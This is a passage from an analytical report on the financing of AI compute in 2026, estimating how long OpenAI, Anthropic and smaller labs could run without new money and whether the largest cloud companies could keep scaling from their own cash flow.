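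Oracle's credit rating is one step above junk. Insurance on its debt cost 3.56 cents per dollar on 25 November, up from less than 0.8 cents a year earlier. By the same calculation as for CoreWeave, the implied chance of default within five years rose from under 7% to about 26%. Oracle's bonds yielded about 9%, so a junk-rated neocloud with a Meta contract could borrow at a lower rate than Oracle, although the debts may have different maturities.

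Oracle responded on 28 October by capping its new financing until its 2030 financial year, and the $20 billion sale five days later reached that cap, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. Oracle said on 20 November that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. To expand further, Oracle would have to use its own cash or arrangements in which someone else buys the chips, such as one it was discussing in October with Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Apollo.

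SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, shows how a credit squeeze can affect equity investment. In late September it borrowed $11 billion at nearly 10%, and on 1 October it completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. The Business Times reported that insuring $1 million of SoftBank's debt cost more than $40,000 a year in October, up from less than $27,000 in January. OpenAI doesn't have to repay the investment as it would a loan, but it may get less money in future if SoftBank can no longer borrow.

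Higher rates added little to the incumbents' costs. Their spreads rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 points for all highly rated companies, according to 董. On $214 billion of debt, a quarter of a point costs about $0.5 billion a year. Government yields also rose, and the two increases took the average yield on highly rated technology bonds to about 6%, 1.4 points higher than a year earlier. If the incumbents paid the full 1.4 points on all $214 billion, they would spend an extra $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their planned capital spending of about $700 billion.

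The incumbents are more likely to run into limits on how much debt lenders will hold. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that the difficulty could be finding buyers for more debt that depends on the same few companies. A large European bank said it was near its limit for the sector, and some insurers had said months earlier that they were near theirs.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

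In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later sought up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and on 1 December it had still not finished raising the money and had given investors more time, as Exame (2026) reported. It also postponed its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that some advisers had never seen so little interest from wealthy private clients.

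Investors still backed OpenAI. They had committed $122 billion in a round that closed in March, and SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia were among those expected to join the new round. But OpenAI was having more trouble raising money than at any time since it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and it was using up billions of dollars a month.

Anthropic went to the public markets in the same weeks and sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price. Observer breaks down the money:

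- Anthropic sold new shares for about $79.4 billion, and existing shareholders sold another $2 billion.
- Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each in a separate sale at the same price, and five other technology companies bought $6 billion between them.
- Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion after fees and expenses.

Strategic investors, which also supply Anthropic or resell its products, provided about a quarter of the money. Google and AMD had already promised some of it. The public offering would have set a record even without the strategic investors, but Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion that investors had initially expected.

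Independence alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI struggled. The clearest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is the size of their losses. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Investors seem to have favoured the lab with the more dependable income, much as lenders did with data centres. This counts against a simple version of the consolidation view, in which a shock harms every lab without a rich parent. It fits a version in which only the strongest independent labs can raise money, so fewer of them remain after a shock.

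A lab with plenty of cash can still lose compute if its suppliers can't borrow. Anthropic warned investors that its computing providers depend on outside financing and that without it capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

### What did companies cancel or postpone?

| Project or sale | What happened | Main reported cause |
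|---|---|---|
| Listings of AirTrunk's property trust and SB Energy | Pulled or paused in October | A fall in AI shares and higher borrowing costs |
| A $5 billion listing by Firmus, a data-centre company | Pulled or paused in October | Doubts about its revenue forecasts and about $30 billion of debt |
| Private debt sale by QTS, a data-centre operator | Reduced from about $800 million to $300 million in November | QTS refused to pay much higher yields |
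| Oracle's New Mexico data centre | Late power supply, with some debt trading near 80 cents on the dollar | Power permits |
| Oracle's Wisconsin data centres | Opening likely to slip from 2028 to 2029 or later | Slow approval of a power grid |
| Loans tied to Chinese firms | Billions of dollars paused in November | New US limits on access to chips |

Most of the financial setbacks in the table affected share listings and the price of debt, and did not necessarily stop construction. QTS had planned to use the proceeds of its debt sale to replace an existing bank loan, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*, and it could keep that loan instead. In early October, 董 found that no major debt deal had been withdrawn. Developers were still paying the higher rates because they wanted to open their sites quickly.

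The two Oracle sites had problems with electricity before they had problems with lenders, and the resulting delays made the debt riskier. Oracle had planned to use profits from Wisconsin to help repay money it borrowed for a site in Texas. If Wisconsin opens in 2029, Oracle will have only about a year before the Texas debt falls due. A credit squeeze could turn a modest construction delay into a cancelled project, although Oracle hadn't cancelled either site.

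CoreWeave's accounts contain a stronger hint of a slowdown in chip purchases. It reported capital spending of $14.5 billion in the third quarter and $30.65 billion in the first nine months. In November it forecast $37 billion to $39 billion for the whole year. If the forecast uses the same definition of capital spending, fourth-quarter spending would be $6.4 billion to $8.4 billion, roughly half the third-quarter figure. The drop could reflect scarce money, or several large deliveries may have arrived in the third quarter.

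It's harder to tell whether any lab cut a frontier training run to save money, because labs seldom publish their training schedules and could shrink or delay a run without announcing it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, but it gave safety as the reason.

### Why the test is weak

CoreWeave's December loan was sold only about two months after its bonds fell. Data centres take a long time to build, so any damage to compute supply would appear mostly in 2027 and 2028.

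The squeeze was also much milder than a funding freeze. Anthropic, SpaceX and the incumbents could still raise tens of billions of dollars, and CoreWeave could borrow against a good contract. We can therefore learn little from the episode about what a freeze or a demand crash would do.

Other events moved prices at the same time. Rising government yields would have made AI debt more expensive even if investors had no new doubts about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly left in November, and CoreWeave's shares jumped 22% on the Monday after he came back. Weak demand may also have caused some of the squeeze, since it would have given developers reason to invest less even if lenders were willing. Businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card issuer, had stopped increasing their spending on AI in July, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone.

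Safety pauses make the effect on training particularly hard to isolate. OpenAI also paused some of its training for safety reasons in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company's delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and did not follow a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A cash shortage is unlikely to have been the real reason, since Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion eleven days earlier.

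Chip deliveries are a better guide than release dates to whether the squeeze is slowing AI progress. A lasting shortage of money would leave the industry with fewer new chips in 2027 and 2028 than it had planned, whereas a lab that pauses for safety keeps its chips and can use them for other work. If Anthropic's next model arrives late in 2027, someone comparing release dates could easily blame the squeeze for a delay caused by a safety pause.

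## How long could independent labs run without new money?

OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion at the end of September 2026, so neither would have collapsed in the first months of a funding freeze. How long they could have held out is a matter of runway:

runway = (cash + firmly committed funding) ÷ yearly cash burn

Cash burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in. It includes payments the company cannot cancel, such as take-or-pay bills for computing capacity it no longer wants. Firmly committed funding is money a lender or investor must provide on request. OpenAI's unfinished round of up to $20 billion doesn't count, because investors could still withdraw.

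### Why a loss is not cash burn

OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, but about $30 billion of that loss involved no cash. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026) explains that OpenAI's investors used to hold convertible rights instead of ordinary shares, and that accounting rules treat such rights as debt. As OpenAI became more valuable, so did the rights, and OpenAI recorded the increase as a loss. Excluding this and other non-cash items, such as pay in shares, the loss was $8 billion.

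Anthropic's accounts have the same quirk. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion of it.

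A loss can also understate cash burn, because a lab that buys chips or pays a cloud provider in advance spends the cash at once but records the cost over several years.

### OpenAI's runway

At the end of September, OpenAI had over $130 billion "on its balance sheet", by its own account (Hindustan Times, 2026). The phrase is vague, but the sum could plausibly all be cash. OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of 2025, according to Dawn.fi's *Tekoälyjätti OpenAI tekee jättimäisiä tappioita* (2026), and then raised $122 billion. After nine months of cash burn at $45 billion a year, it would have had about $138 billion left, or less if some investors had not yet paid.

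Dividing $130 billion by the operating loss gives a rough estimate of the runway. At $13.5 billion a quarter, or $54 billion a year, the money would last about 2.4 years. But Kommersant, citing the *WSJ*, reported that $2.6 billion of the quarterly loss was pay in shares. That pay uses no cash, and excluding it extends the estimate to about 3 years.

OpenAI's own cash forecasts are a better basis for an estimate. OpenAI forecast that it would burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). In September, it forecast a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (CNA, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, 2026). If both forecasts hold, OpenAI would burn an average of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

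The table below starts on 30 September 2026 and assumes that OpenAI burns $15 billion in the last quarter of the year. This is slightly above its quarterly average because its spending surged in the second half.

| Assumption | How long $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| Operating losses continue at the third-quarter rate | 2.4 years |
| The same, without pay in shares | 3.0 years |
| OpenAI's cash forecasts are right | 2.4 years |
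| From 2027, revenue is $21 billion a year below forecast (20% of the 2027 figure) | 1.9 years |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion a year and spending goes ahead as planned | 1.4 years |

The quick answer of 2.4 years is about right, but only because two errors roughly offset each other. It overstates the burn in 2027 and misses the rise afterwards. The last two rows are somewhat too pessimistic, because a few costs fall when customers use less. They are still plausible, because the forecast for 2027 relies on revenue tripling to $105 billion, and in November OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

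OpenAI's forecasts have also moved a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives the first three rows:

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Burn in 2026, $ billion | Burn in 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 | 20 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 17 | 35 |
| Early 2026 | 25 | 57 |
| December 2026 (as reported) | 45 | 40 |

The expected burn for 2026 rose more than fivefold in under two years. In the December forecast, the two-year total barely changes from early 2026, but much of the spending comes earlier. This shortens the runway because the cash goes out before the revenue that should replace it arrives.

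The table omits OpenAI's $750 billion of compute commitments because the forecasts presumably include them already. OpenAI has signed contracts for roughly seven-eighths of the about $856 billion it expects to spend on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030. These commitments limit how much it could cut if revenue fell short. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, and outsiders don't know how many of the contracts it could cancel.

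### Was OpenAI's revenue $70 billion or $50 billion?

Reports in late September put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $70 billion. Documents it shared with investors put the figure at close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, more precisely $68 billion, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it comparable with Anthropic's revenue, which includes sales through cloud partners.

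Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports instead that investors added 70% growth to an August estimate of $40 billion, which also comes to $68 billion. Both accounts could be true if the $40 billion was already a gross figure. OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, but if revenue ended the quarter at $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion.

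Gross revenue includes money that partners keep, so the lower figure is the one to use for estimating runway. That difference also explains why OpenAI's apparent $20 billion drop in October wasn't a loss of sales. The flat revenue since then is more worrying, with an annualised figure of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

### Anthropic's runway

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its November share sales brought in about $104.8 billion after fees, and banks have given it a $15 billion credit line. These total about $252 billion, minus an undisclosed sum Anthropic will use to pay taxes on employees' shares.

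Against this, Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion fell due within 12 months of 30 September (Asianet Newsable, 2026). At that rate, $252 billion would cover about 3.6 years of bills, but this estimate is wrong because it leaves out Anthropic's revenue and holds the bills at their first-year level.

The bills will rise steeply. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to come due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That leaves about $120 billion a year after the first year.

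Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Its spending on compute was $9.9 billion, and its adjusted operating income, which appears to leave out non-cash charges, was $2.5 billion. Its other cash costs were therefore about $4.6 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year. If those other costs stay the same and the commitments cover all of its compute, the $252 billion lasts as follows:

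| Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 | Gap in the first year | Yearly gap after that | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $21 billion | $70 billion | 4.3 years |
| Halves to $34 billion a year | $55 billion | $104 billion | 2.9 years |
| Doubles to $136 billion a year | None | $2 billion | Beyond 2030 |

Anthropic could thus survive a freeze of several years even if its sales stopped growing. OpenAI could not, on its present plans. It has signed up for more compute by the end of the decade than Anthropic has, with a little over half the cash and, in the third quarter, $10 billion of revenue to Anthropic's $17 billion. (The comparison flatters Anthropic slightly, because of its gross method.)

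It would be extreme, but possible, for revenue to halve. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for what it has ordered.

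The table may also leave out some spending. Anthropic's $900.9 billion total excludes its plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because these deals have no fixed dollar amount. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, at much higher prices than in its long contracts, because it had more customers than it could serve.

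How much could Anthropic cancel? An earlier draft of its prospectus, covering $518 billion of planned spending, described about 80% as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The terms vary by supplier:

| Supplier | Size of commitment | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion of equipment leases | No, except after a default |
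| Google | About $121 billion | It must pay any shortfall in its spending |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely, on 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

The SpaceX contract, which SpaceX took on with Elon Musk's xAI, would be by far the most useful one to cancel in a crisis. It runs only until 2029, so if Anthropic counts all of it as a commitment, it makes up about a quarter of the bills due before December 2030. Cancelling it would let Anthropic run considerably longer without new money, but the company would lose the chips.

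### Smaller labs

Private labs such as Mistral in France, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have no prospectus, so outsiders can't work out how long their money would last. Even a lab that could survive for years might not be able to stay at the frontier. For example, a lab with $2 billion that burns $400 million a year could operate for five years, twice as long as OpenAI. But if the next generation of training runs costs $1 billion to $10 billion each, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected, the lab's entire savings would pay for two runs at most and possibly for only a fifth of one. It could survive a long funding freeze by doing small-scale research, but it would no longer be a frontier developer.

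### What have strategic investors promised?

Anthropic has the best-documented backers. Most of them also sell it something:

| Backer | Money provided or promised | What the backer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $13 billion by June 2026 and up to $20 billion more | 14.7% of Anthropic and a large cloud customer until 2036 |
| Google | $10 billion in November, on top of earlier investments | 13.7% of Anthropic, cloud revenue and chip sales |
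| Nvidia | $10 billion in November | Shares and demand for its chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion in November, a loan of up to $42 billion, and guarantees | Its largest compute customer in 2027 |
| AMD | $2.5 billion in November, out of a promised $5 billion | More than $20 billion of expected business |
| Microsoft | $1 billion in November | At least $30 billion of cloud sales |

The chipmakers Micron and TSMC provided the remaining $1.5 billion of November's $26 billion placement. The buyers' shares generally carry no votes, so none of them gained control through the placement. Google had already promised its $10 billion, so adding the placement to Google's earlier promises would count that money twice.

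A strategic investor can recover much of its investment as sales. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported that when Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Amazon is in a similar position, and Fortune (2026) valued its stake at about $74 billion before Anthropic's price more than doubled. These investors have good commercial reasons to keep Anthropic in business, so their money is more dependable than an ordinary fund's, but they have less reason to pay for anything they don't sell.

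Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google by issuing convertible notes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If all of it were available, it would add about a year to the runway in the case where revenue stays flat. But Google's November purchase may have used up part of it, and the rest comes with conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes the largest piece, Broadcom's $42 billion:

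- Anthropic may use the money only for certain lease payments on Broadcom equipment.
- The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions.
- If it misses them, Broadcom may also take repayment in shares at 85% of the market price, so that $1 billion of debt becomes about $1.18 billion of shares.

A worse condition of Broadcom's loan is that some defaults would make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and also limit its use of the loan to pay them, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The loan would help with a temporary shortage of cash, but it might be unavailable in the kind of crisis where Anthropic would need it most, so it shouldn't count as firmly committed funding.

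Suppliers can support a lab without giving it cash. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying, which makes the loans cheaper. In October a new company arranged $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees that the lenders will recover 72.5% of the outstanding balance. If Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding, the guaranteed amount would be $43.5 billion. If the equipment then sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $13.5 billion of that amount and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

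OpenAI has relied on Oracle in a similar way. When it tried to build its own data centres in 2025, lenders offered much better terms if Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Its other main backers are Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, and SoftBank. SoftBank has completed its $30 billion investment and is itself trying to raise up to $100 billion from Gulf states, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* reported. SoftBank may therefore invest more in OpenAI, but it has not committed to doing so.

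### Would a shock weaken the backers too?

Labs may not be able to rely on all their backers, because some would be in trouble at the same time. This is clearly true of SoftBank, which was already borrowing at nearly 10% in the mild squeeze of 2026. It is least likely to be true of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon and Google a great deal on paper, but it wouldn't take cash out of their other businesses. All three could probably still support a lab through a weak-borrower squeeze or a funding freeze.

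Broadcom's guarantees on two deals for Anthropic could cost it up to about $72 billion. With the loan, its maximum exposure is about $114 billion, close to the $115 billion it expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. It would lose that much only if Anthropic had drawn the whole loan and the equipment were worthless. But Anthropic is most likely to default in a demand crash, when used chips would be hard to sell and Broadcom's new orders would be falling. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom strong but has warned that several such deals in a short time would raise the risk. An analyst at another agency, KBRA, noted that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's.

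A demand crash would also change what backers want. Amazon loses little by letting a lab go if other customers are waiting for its chips, but if its data centres are half empty, letting Anthropic keep using them on credit costs it almost nothing beyond electricity. Backers could therefore keep providing compute after they had stopped providing cash. They could also ask for a lot in return, perhaps including control.

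### Renegotiating and deferring compute contracts

A lab can't leave a "non-cancellable" contract without the supplier's consent, but suppliers sometimes give it. In April 2026, as OpenAI reportedly missed revenue targets, it renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft and capped its revenue-share payments (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*). The cap is $38 billion, and OpenAI might otherwise have paid $135 billion by 2030, according to Exame's *OpenAI renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026). The $97 billion saving is more than two years of burn at the 2026 rate, but it is presumably already in OpenAI's September forecast, so it doesn't extend the runway further.

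OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Unlike a share of revenue, this fixed commitment doesn't shrink automatically in a bad year. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft less if business goes well, but it has less room to reduce its payments if business goes badly.

A supplier's willingness to release a customer from a contract depends largely on whether it can find another customer. Oracle says that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old equipment paid 20% more than they had originally, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*. When demand is that strong, a lab short of cash could hand back capacity, or pass it on to a competitor, at little cost. That would be harder in a demand crash, when every lab would want to hand back capacity at once.

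Suppliers also differ in how long they can wait for payment. Google could let Anthropic pay a 2027 bill in 2029 and cover the gap from advertising profits. Oracle and CoreWeave have their own lenders to pay, so a similar delay by OpenAI could push them into default. OpenAI may therefore find it harder to defer payments to financially weaker suppliers than to Microsoft, even if the contracts are worded identically.

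The effect on AI progress depends on what the lab defers. If it postpones payment for chips that are already running, the supplier is in effect lending it money and research can continue. If it postpones delivery of new chips, it saves more cash but has less compute than it had planned for 2028 and 2029. A lab with an 18-month runway would probably have to do both.

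## Could the largest technology companies keep scaling on their own?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably keep a lab supplied with compute through a funding freeze. It is less clear that they and Meta could keep building at the pace of the boom, which the strongest form of the consolidation view requires. Blakeley and the AI Now Institute both argue that the largest technology companies can bear losses that would ruin their rivals. Analysts at Gartner, a research firm, expect 80% of neoclouds to close or be absorbed by other companies by 2030, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the case for his own company in October 2025, saying that its core business could "profitably use much more compute" than it had, according to Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* (2025).

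The argument that a financial shock would only consolidate frontier AI progress depends on incumbents being able to pay for chips with their own money. Hindustan Times disputes this, reporting that AI investment has outgrown what these companies' other businesses can fund.

### What their own cash covers

The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 mostly support the sceptics. The figures below for Meta and Amazon come from the companies themselves (Meta, 2026; Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and Microsoft's from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* and IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%，归母净利润 366.29 亿美元、同比增长 32%* (2026).

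| July to September 2026, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon (quarterly average over 12 months) | 42.1 | 52.7 | −10.6 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Microsoft's headline figure for capital spending was higher, at $45.2 billion, probably because it includes leased equipment. Together the four companies took in about $175 billion and spent about $178 billion, but those totals include a surplus at Microsoft, which has no reason to give it to the other three.

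We can estimate what each company could spend in a year without new borrowing by multiplying its quarterly cash from operations by four. Alphabet's figure needs correcting because it included a one-off $5.2 billion payment for a European Commission fine.

| $ billion a year | Spending it could sustain without borrowing | 2026 plan | Share of plan covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 190 | 195–205 | 95% |
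| Amazon | 168 | 220 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 232 | 175 | All of it |
| Meta | 131 | 135–145 | 94% |

If Microsoft kept to its plan and the others cut spending to match their cash flow, the four would spend about $664 billion a year instead of $735 billion, a drop of about a tenth. They could avoid that cut for a while by using savings. Alphabet held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover the $10 billion gap between its cash flow and its planned spending for decades. Amazon's gap is the largest, but its cash from operations grew 29% in a year. Another year of such growth would bring that cash to $217 billion, almost enough for its 2026 plan.

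The estimate ignores payments to shareholders. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to them in the quarter and would still have had enough for its plan. Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends. A company under financial pressure can usually suspend share buybacks before it stops buying chips.

The premise therefore holds for keeping spending at its present level. A funding freeze would not force the incumbents to make deep cuts.

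### Why level spending would still mean slower growth

In the earlier example of a freeze, a company that spent the same amount on chips each year had 2.7 times today's compute after two years, compared with 4.8 times on the old trend. To stay on that trend, it would have to raise its spending by about 63% a year, because its compute must grow 2.2-fold annually while each dollar buys 1.35 times as much as the year before (2.2 ÷ 1.35 = 1.63). The incumbents have recently raised spending at least this fast. Amazon plans to spend 72% more in 2026 than the $128 billion it spent in 2025, and Meta plans to nearly double its 2025 spending.

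If the company cut spending by a tenth and held it there, it would have 2.6 times today's compute after two years, only slightly less than with flat spending. Losing access to credit would therefore do harm mostly by preventing spending increases, and someone who checked only whether the incumbents had cut their budgets would miss nearly all of that harm.

The next table shows how much outside money the incumbents would need to stay on trend if their cash from operations grows 25% in 2027, which is close to current revenue growth at Alphabet and Meta.

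| 2027, $ billion | Spending needed to stay on trend | Cash from operations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 326 | 238 | 88 |
| Amazon | 359 | 210 | 149 |
| Microsoft | 285 | 290 | None |
| Meta | 228 | 164 | 64 |

The gaps add up to about $300 billion, well above the $214 billion that the four companies borrowed between January and mid-October 2026. Alphabet could fill its gap from savings until about the autumn of 2028. That may be optimistic, because its cash from operations was no higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, even excluding the fine. If cash from operations stayed flat, the savings would run out by the spring of 2028. Meta's savings of $82 billion would last roughly a year.

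A short freeze might therefore have little effect on Alphabet or Microsoft, if they were willing to spend their savings. In a freeze of two years or more, all four companies would fall behind the old trend.

It is unclear from the companies' guidance for 2027 whether they intend to stay on their current spending path. Alphabet expects capital spending to "increase significantly", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Meta expects to continue "investing aggressively", but neither had given a dollar figure by the end of October. Amazon expects revenue at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would be hard without many more data centres.

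Microsoft was more cautious, planning to spend $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and expecting positive free cash flow for the financial year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. That would bring its 2026 spending to about $168 billion, slightly below its plan. Microsoft attributed an earlier shortfall to late deliveries by suppliers and said its plans had not changed.

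### Meta's thin margin

Meta's deficit was small in the third quarter, but it would be much larger in the fourth if Meta met its spending plan. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* reported that Meta had spent just over $85 billion by the end of September. To meet its plan, Meta would have to spend roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in the last three months of the year. Even if cash from operations rose by 15%, in line with Meta's revenue forecast, it would fall $12 billion to $22 billion short of that spending.

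Meta also faces large legal payouts. In August it agreed to pay US states up to $18.6 billion, and in October a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico another $25 billion. If the ruling stands, the two payouts could use up more than half of Meta's savings.

CNBC reported that Meta also plans to spend about $825 billion on leases and other contracts over the coming years, including more than $450 billion that it cannot cancel. If the non-cancellable payments were spread evenly over 15 years, they would cost $30 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Meta's present cash from operations. The Insider's *Meta потратит $279 млрд на аренду дата-центров ИИ* (2026) reported that leases not yet on Meta's balance sheet rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in the second quarter alone. Computer Weekly's *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers* (2025) quoted Meta's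 finance chief as saying in October 2025 that the company was "focused on preserving maximum long-term flexibility".

Leases also make the no-borrowing estimates too generous. Meta's landlords usually borrow to build, so a funding freeze could halt construction. Meta would then have to pay for the construction itself or go without the sites. The same problem affects the other large cloud companies. Together with Oracle, the four incumbents have agreed to $1.2 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and have promised to buy $1.5 trillion of goods, according to Hindustan Times.

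Binding commitments can help AI progress by making a sudden stop less likely. Meta's leases would make it poorer, but they would also require it to take over the buildings its landlords manage to finish in 2027 and 2028, even if its managers wanted to cut back. It would then have a strong reason to fill those buildings with chips.

### Would a failed lab take the clouds down with it?

The cloud companies justify much of their building by pointing to their backlogs of signed contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of them. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026) gives estimates by the investment bank Jefferies for the second quarter of 2026:

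| Cloud company | Two labs' share of backlog | Two labs' share of cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45–50% | 6%, expected to reach 12–18% in the third quarter |
| Google | 40% | 45% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 25% |

The revenue shares for AWS, Google Cloud Platform and Microsoft's Azure are outside estimates, and Google's may be too high. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reported that Anthropic's deal alone made up more than 40% of Google's backlog. But Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reported that Anthropic's amended prospectus showed a binding minimum of $121.3 billion. That is about 24% of the $514 billion backlog Google reported in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Some of the $200 billion may be spending that Anthropic expects but has not promised.

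The labs' spending sets a rough upper limit on the immediate loss. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. In the spring, OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, or about $11 billion a quarter. If both labs stopped paying their suppliers, the suppliers would lose about $21 billion a quarter, equal to 15% of the cash that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft take in from operations. Those three would lose less than that because the labs also pay Oracle, CoreWeave and others, although OpenAI's spending rose later in the year, which would raise the total. The three companies could survive such a loss, but it would wipe out Microsoft's surplus if most of it fell on Microsoft.

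Future construction would suffer more. Sean points out that Anthropic pays for capacity only as its suppliers deliver it. A lab on those terms that failed in 2027 would have paid nothing towards most of the chips due in 2028, and a cloud company would then have to find other customers or cancel the orders.

It might find those customers quickly if a lab failed for lack of funding while people still wanted its products. Users of ChatGPT would move to other AI systems, which would need chips to serve them. Amazon said in the summer that it could not meet all of its 2026 demand even by spending $220 billion. If demand crashed, however, there would be few other customers, and the cloud companies would have strong reasons to stop building.

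Microsoft has become somewhat less dependent on OpenAI. In February, OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or $281 billion, according to Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟*. By September the backlog had grown to $677 billion. If Jefferies' estimate still applies, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for $200 billion to $270 billion of that.

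### Can shareholders make them stop?

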